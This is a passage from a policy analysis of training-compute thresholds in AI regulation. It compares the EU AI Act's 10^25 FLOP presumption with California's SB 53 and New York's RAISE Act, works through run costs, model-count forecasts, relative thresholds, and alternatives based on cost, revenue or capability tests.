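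A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's SB 53 requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a $100 million threshold for training costs, but the amended law uses California's revenue threshold.

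### The dispute over the EU's 10^25

The EU negotiated its threshold of 10^25 in 2023. By July 2025, France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

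The Commission can change the figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

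The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the 10^25 threshold unchanged and keeps the Commission's power to change it.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is a good argument for raising the threshold above 10^25 FLOP. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about 50 times as much compute as the threshold, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be among the most advanced. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of that size in 2026 produces a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute in 2023. Lawmakers who were worried about what models could do in 2023 would then have a reason to lower the threshold.

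### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

On H100s at 40% utilisation, a run at the American threshold takes

10^26 FLOP ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70 million H100-hours

or about a month on 100,000 chips. It costs $119 million at the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour and $165 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35. Utilisation matters even more than the rent. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60%, which at $2.35 an hour means anything from $330 million down to $110 million.

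If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the $165 million run will cost about $33 million in four years. MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers discussed earlier, spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. That is less than the run costs now, but more than four times what it would cost in four years. A run at the EU's threshold costs a tenth as much, about $17 million now and $3.3 million in four years.

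If the limit were $100 million instead, the largest exempt training run would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the March 2026 rental price. After four years of falling computing prices, it would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The amount of compute that a dollar limit corresponds to also changes with rental prices. In October 2025, $100 million paid for 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost $83 million in October, below a $100 million limit, and $115 million in March, above it. SB 1047 would have had this problem because it based the cost on average cloud prices at the start of training.

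SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, which would have protected small developers as prices fell. At the March 2026 rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million, so the compute threshold would have decided which models the bill covered. After about 15 months of falling prices, the same run would cost less than $100 million, and the dollar limit would have started to exempt some runs above 10^26 FLOP.

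None of these thresholds depends on the number format. A developer who trains at 8 bits instead of 16 can do 10^26 operations on H100s in half the time and for half the money, but the legal count stays the same. The same was true of the second threshold in the 2023 US order, under which companies had to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, but only 6,700 GB300s at 4 bits. Weighting operations by bit length, as the export rules do with TPP, would remove most of the difference.

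### How many models exceed a fixed threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. It forecasts future counts by projecting global AI compute, then dividing the share used for training among runs of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts its forecast from investment in the largest training run.

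| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | – | 10 | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 | – | 30 (10–80) | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2028 | – | 80 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61–528) | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. Both forecast rapid growth in the number of models, but Epoch AI expects about 80 models above 10^26 almost a year earlier than Kumar and Manning do. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would exclude about half of the models it would otherwise cover by the end of 2028.

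Both forecasts probably undercount models far below the largest ones. They rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it is highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. Of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2025, only 156 were notable. Epoch AI also counts a base model and later versions built from it, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model, though a regulator might count them separately.

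Epoch AI's results depend little on how fast chips improve. In its scenarios for 2030, the largest hardware investment is more than 30 times the smallest, while the ranges it considers plausible for chip performance and the length of training runs are far narrower.

The number of models matters because someone has to check them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. Kumar and Manning's median implies an average of about 37 new models a year above 10^25 between April 2025 and the end of 2028, or about one a year for each member of the unit. There would be fewer at first and more towards the end. Some of these models may fall outside the Act, for example if their developers don't offer them in Europe.

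### Limits that follow the largest run

A threshold can also be relative, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold like this would cover 14–16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6–35. The EU's unit would then have two or three people for each new model.

But a relative limit can change abruptly. A limit set at a tenth of Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If another developer then announced a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit would jump to 4 × 10^26, and every model between the old and new limits would lose its extra oversight without having become any safer. A company planning a run wouldn't know which rules would apply when it finished. Erben and colleagues add that developers could influence the limit by choosing when to disclose a large run.

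Basing the limit on the trend across several large models would reduce these problems. Regulators could also publish the expected limits in advance. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so if regulators review the limit every six months, they have to set it for runs about twice as large as today's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also envisages a threshold that starts at 10^26 and rises so that it covers only a few models.

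Regulators have to decide what they want to keep constant before choosing a method. The table starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a cost of $165 million, and assumes recent trends continue for four years.

| What stays constant | Yearly change in the threshold | Threshold after four years | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | divided by 3 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $0.4 million |
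| Training compute | none | 10^26 FLOP | $33 million |
| Cost of the run | multiplied by 1.49 | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP | $165 million |
| Distance from the largest run | multiplied by 5 | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | $21 billion |

The largest runs probably can't keep growing fivefold a year for four years, so the last row is an upper limit, but the results still differ too much for any compromise figure to serve all these aims. A threshold that tracks what models can do would soon apply to university projects, while one that tracks the largest runs would leave out models far more capable than today's best. Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that follows the largest runs and covers the 10–20 most advanced models. Epoch AI projects that the 10^26 they recommend would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027, so it would already need to rise by then.

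California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Why regulators count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider training compute the best available measure for deciding which models to examine. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and a developer who uses less to avoid the rules usually gets a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so a threshold spares small developers, at least at first. The most practical advantage is that developers can estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test yet.

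There are two ways to calculate training compute. One is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. The other is a rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods' estimates can differ by a factor of two. That difference is tolerable for a threshold because the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every five months. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. Cloud companies could also confirm a customer's chip-hours without seeing the model.

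For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active ones. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. This is below the EU's threshold, but a model of the same size that used all its parameters would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the same data, which is above it.

The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows this once it has fixed the design and allocated the chips, shortly before the main training run. Large runs typically last two to six months, which gives the Commission time to prepare its tests.

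### What training compute leaves out

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, because smaller models often outperform larger ones. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers from the AI company Cohere, cites Hooker's work. Erben and colleagues accept that smaller models will catch up as algorithms improve, but reply that the threshold only has to capture the most advanced models and that the Commission can designate a dangerous smaller model individually.

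The reply is convincing for the largest models, where developers have mostly used better algorithms to build more capable models rather than to save compute. It is weaker for small models, because a developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, which may hear of a dangerous model only after its release. If anyone can already download the model by then, it is too late to withdraw it by designating it.

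Some of a model's ability comes from computing done after training, since a reasoning model gives better answers if the user pays for longer reasoning. Erben and colleagues consider this computing a matter for the model's users and don't count it as training compute. That keeps the rule simple, but the same amount of training compute can then correspond to very different abilities. Regulators can partly correct for this by letting models use plenty of computing during tests.

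Compute is harder to count for distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. The small model's own run may take little compute, but it benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. If regulators added the larger model's training compute, all models distilled from one above 10^26 FLOP would exceed the threshold, even weak ones. If they added only the compute for generating the training text, they would have to decide whether to include discarded text, since a developer might generate 100 answers and keep one. Erben and colleagues would rather treat general-purpose generated text like any other data set and leave out the compute used to produce it. New York's original RAISE Act separately covered a model distilled from a regulated one if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

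Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and having its answers scored, has become a bigger problem for the thresholds. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1% to the compute and at most 14%. They also cited estimates that improvements made after the main run, including this later training, could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the original compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

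By 2025, DeepSeek was spending about 20% of R1's training compute on this later stage. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, now recommend counting all compute that directly changes the released model's parameters. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning and other later training. That seems right, because developers could otherwise avoid the threshold by moving compute out of the main run.

Even a complete count would not be enough if developers kept reusing old base models and made them much more capable with a little additional training. Erben and colleagues say this would make the thresholds useless, but they saw no sign of it in 2025.

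### A filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would decide which protective measures the model needs. Regulators could demand some precautions before testing, as long as they dropped any that proved unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes a threshold as a trigger for reports and evaluations.

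This answers much of the criticism, because a filter can be inaccurate if its mistakes have minor consequences. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to submit a notification and run some tests. The right threshold therefore depends on what the law requires above it. If the only duty is to notify, a threshold of 10^25 does little harm even if it covers hundreds of models. The EU attaches more expensive duties to that threshold, which strengthens the case for raising it.

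The filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some of them. Regulators could also look for models that score unusually well for their reported compute, a method Erben and colleagues suggest for catching false reports.

### Money and ability as alternatives

Training costs are harder to define than training compute. Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what they include, so whether it would exceed a $100 million limit depends on which costs a law counts. A law can prescribe a formula for the cost, as SB 1047 did, but the result then depends on market prices. A fixed dollar limit does have one advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it allows more compute as computing gets cheaper and so continues to exempt small runs. Erben and colleagues overlook this when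 they say that a cost threshold has little advantage.

Revenue is much easier to check because companies already report it to investors or tax authorities, and it doesn't depend on chip prices. But it doesn't measure anything about the model. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model and escape SB 53's full duties, while a retailer with enough revenue would face them as soon as it trained any model above the compute threshold. Lawmakers can sensibly use revenue to exempt developers who can't afford expensive duties, but they shouldn't use it to decide which models to examine.

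Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what concerns regulators. But regulators can run them only after training, and the results depend on how they phrase the tasks. A developer could also deliberately train a model to do badly on them. Combining many tests into one score makes this harder, but models improve so quickly that tests soon become too easy to distinguish the best ones.

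*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but asks for a capability test as an additional option. That would suit the EU's system well, because a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP could use the results to show that the model isn't among the most advanced.

Some risks depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of bias in a widely used model and proposes counting the people who interact with the model directly. Nobody can know that number before release, so this count can only supplement a compute threshold.

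Of the laws in force, SB 53 deals best with falling computing costs. Its compute threshold will apply to more and more developers, but those with little revenue will have only the lighter duties. The EU's threshold has no revenue test. Unless the Commission raises it, a small company that spends $3.3 million on a training run in 2030 will have to notify the Commission and either take on the full duties or persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.
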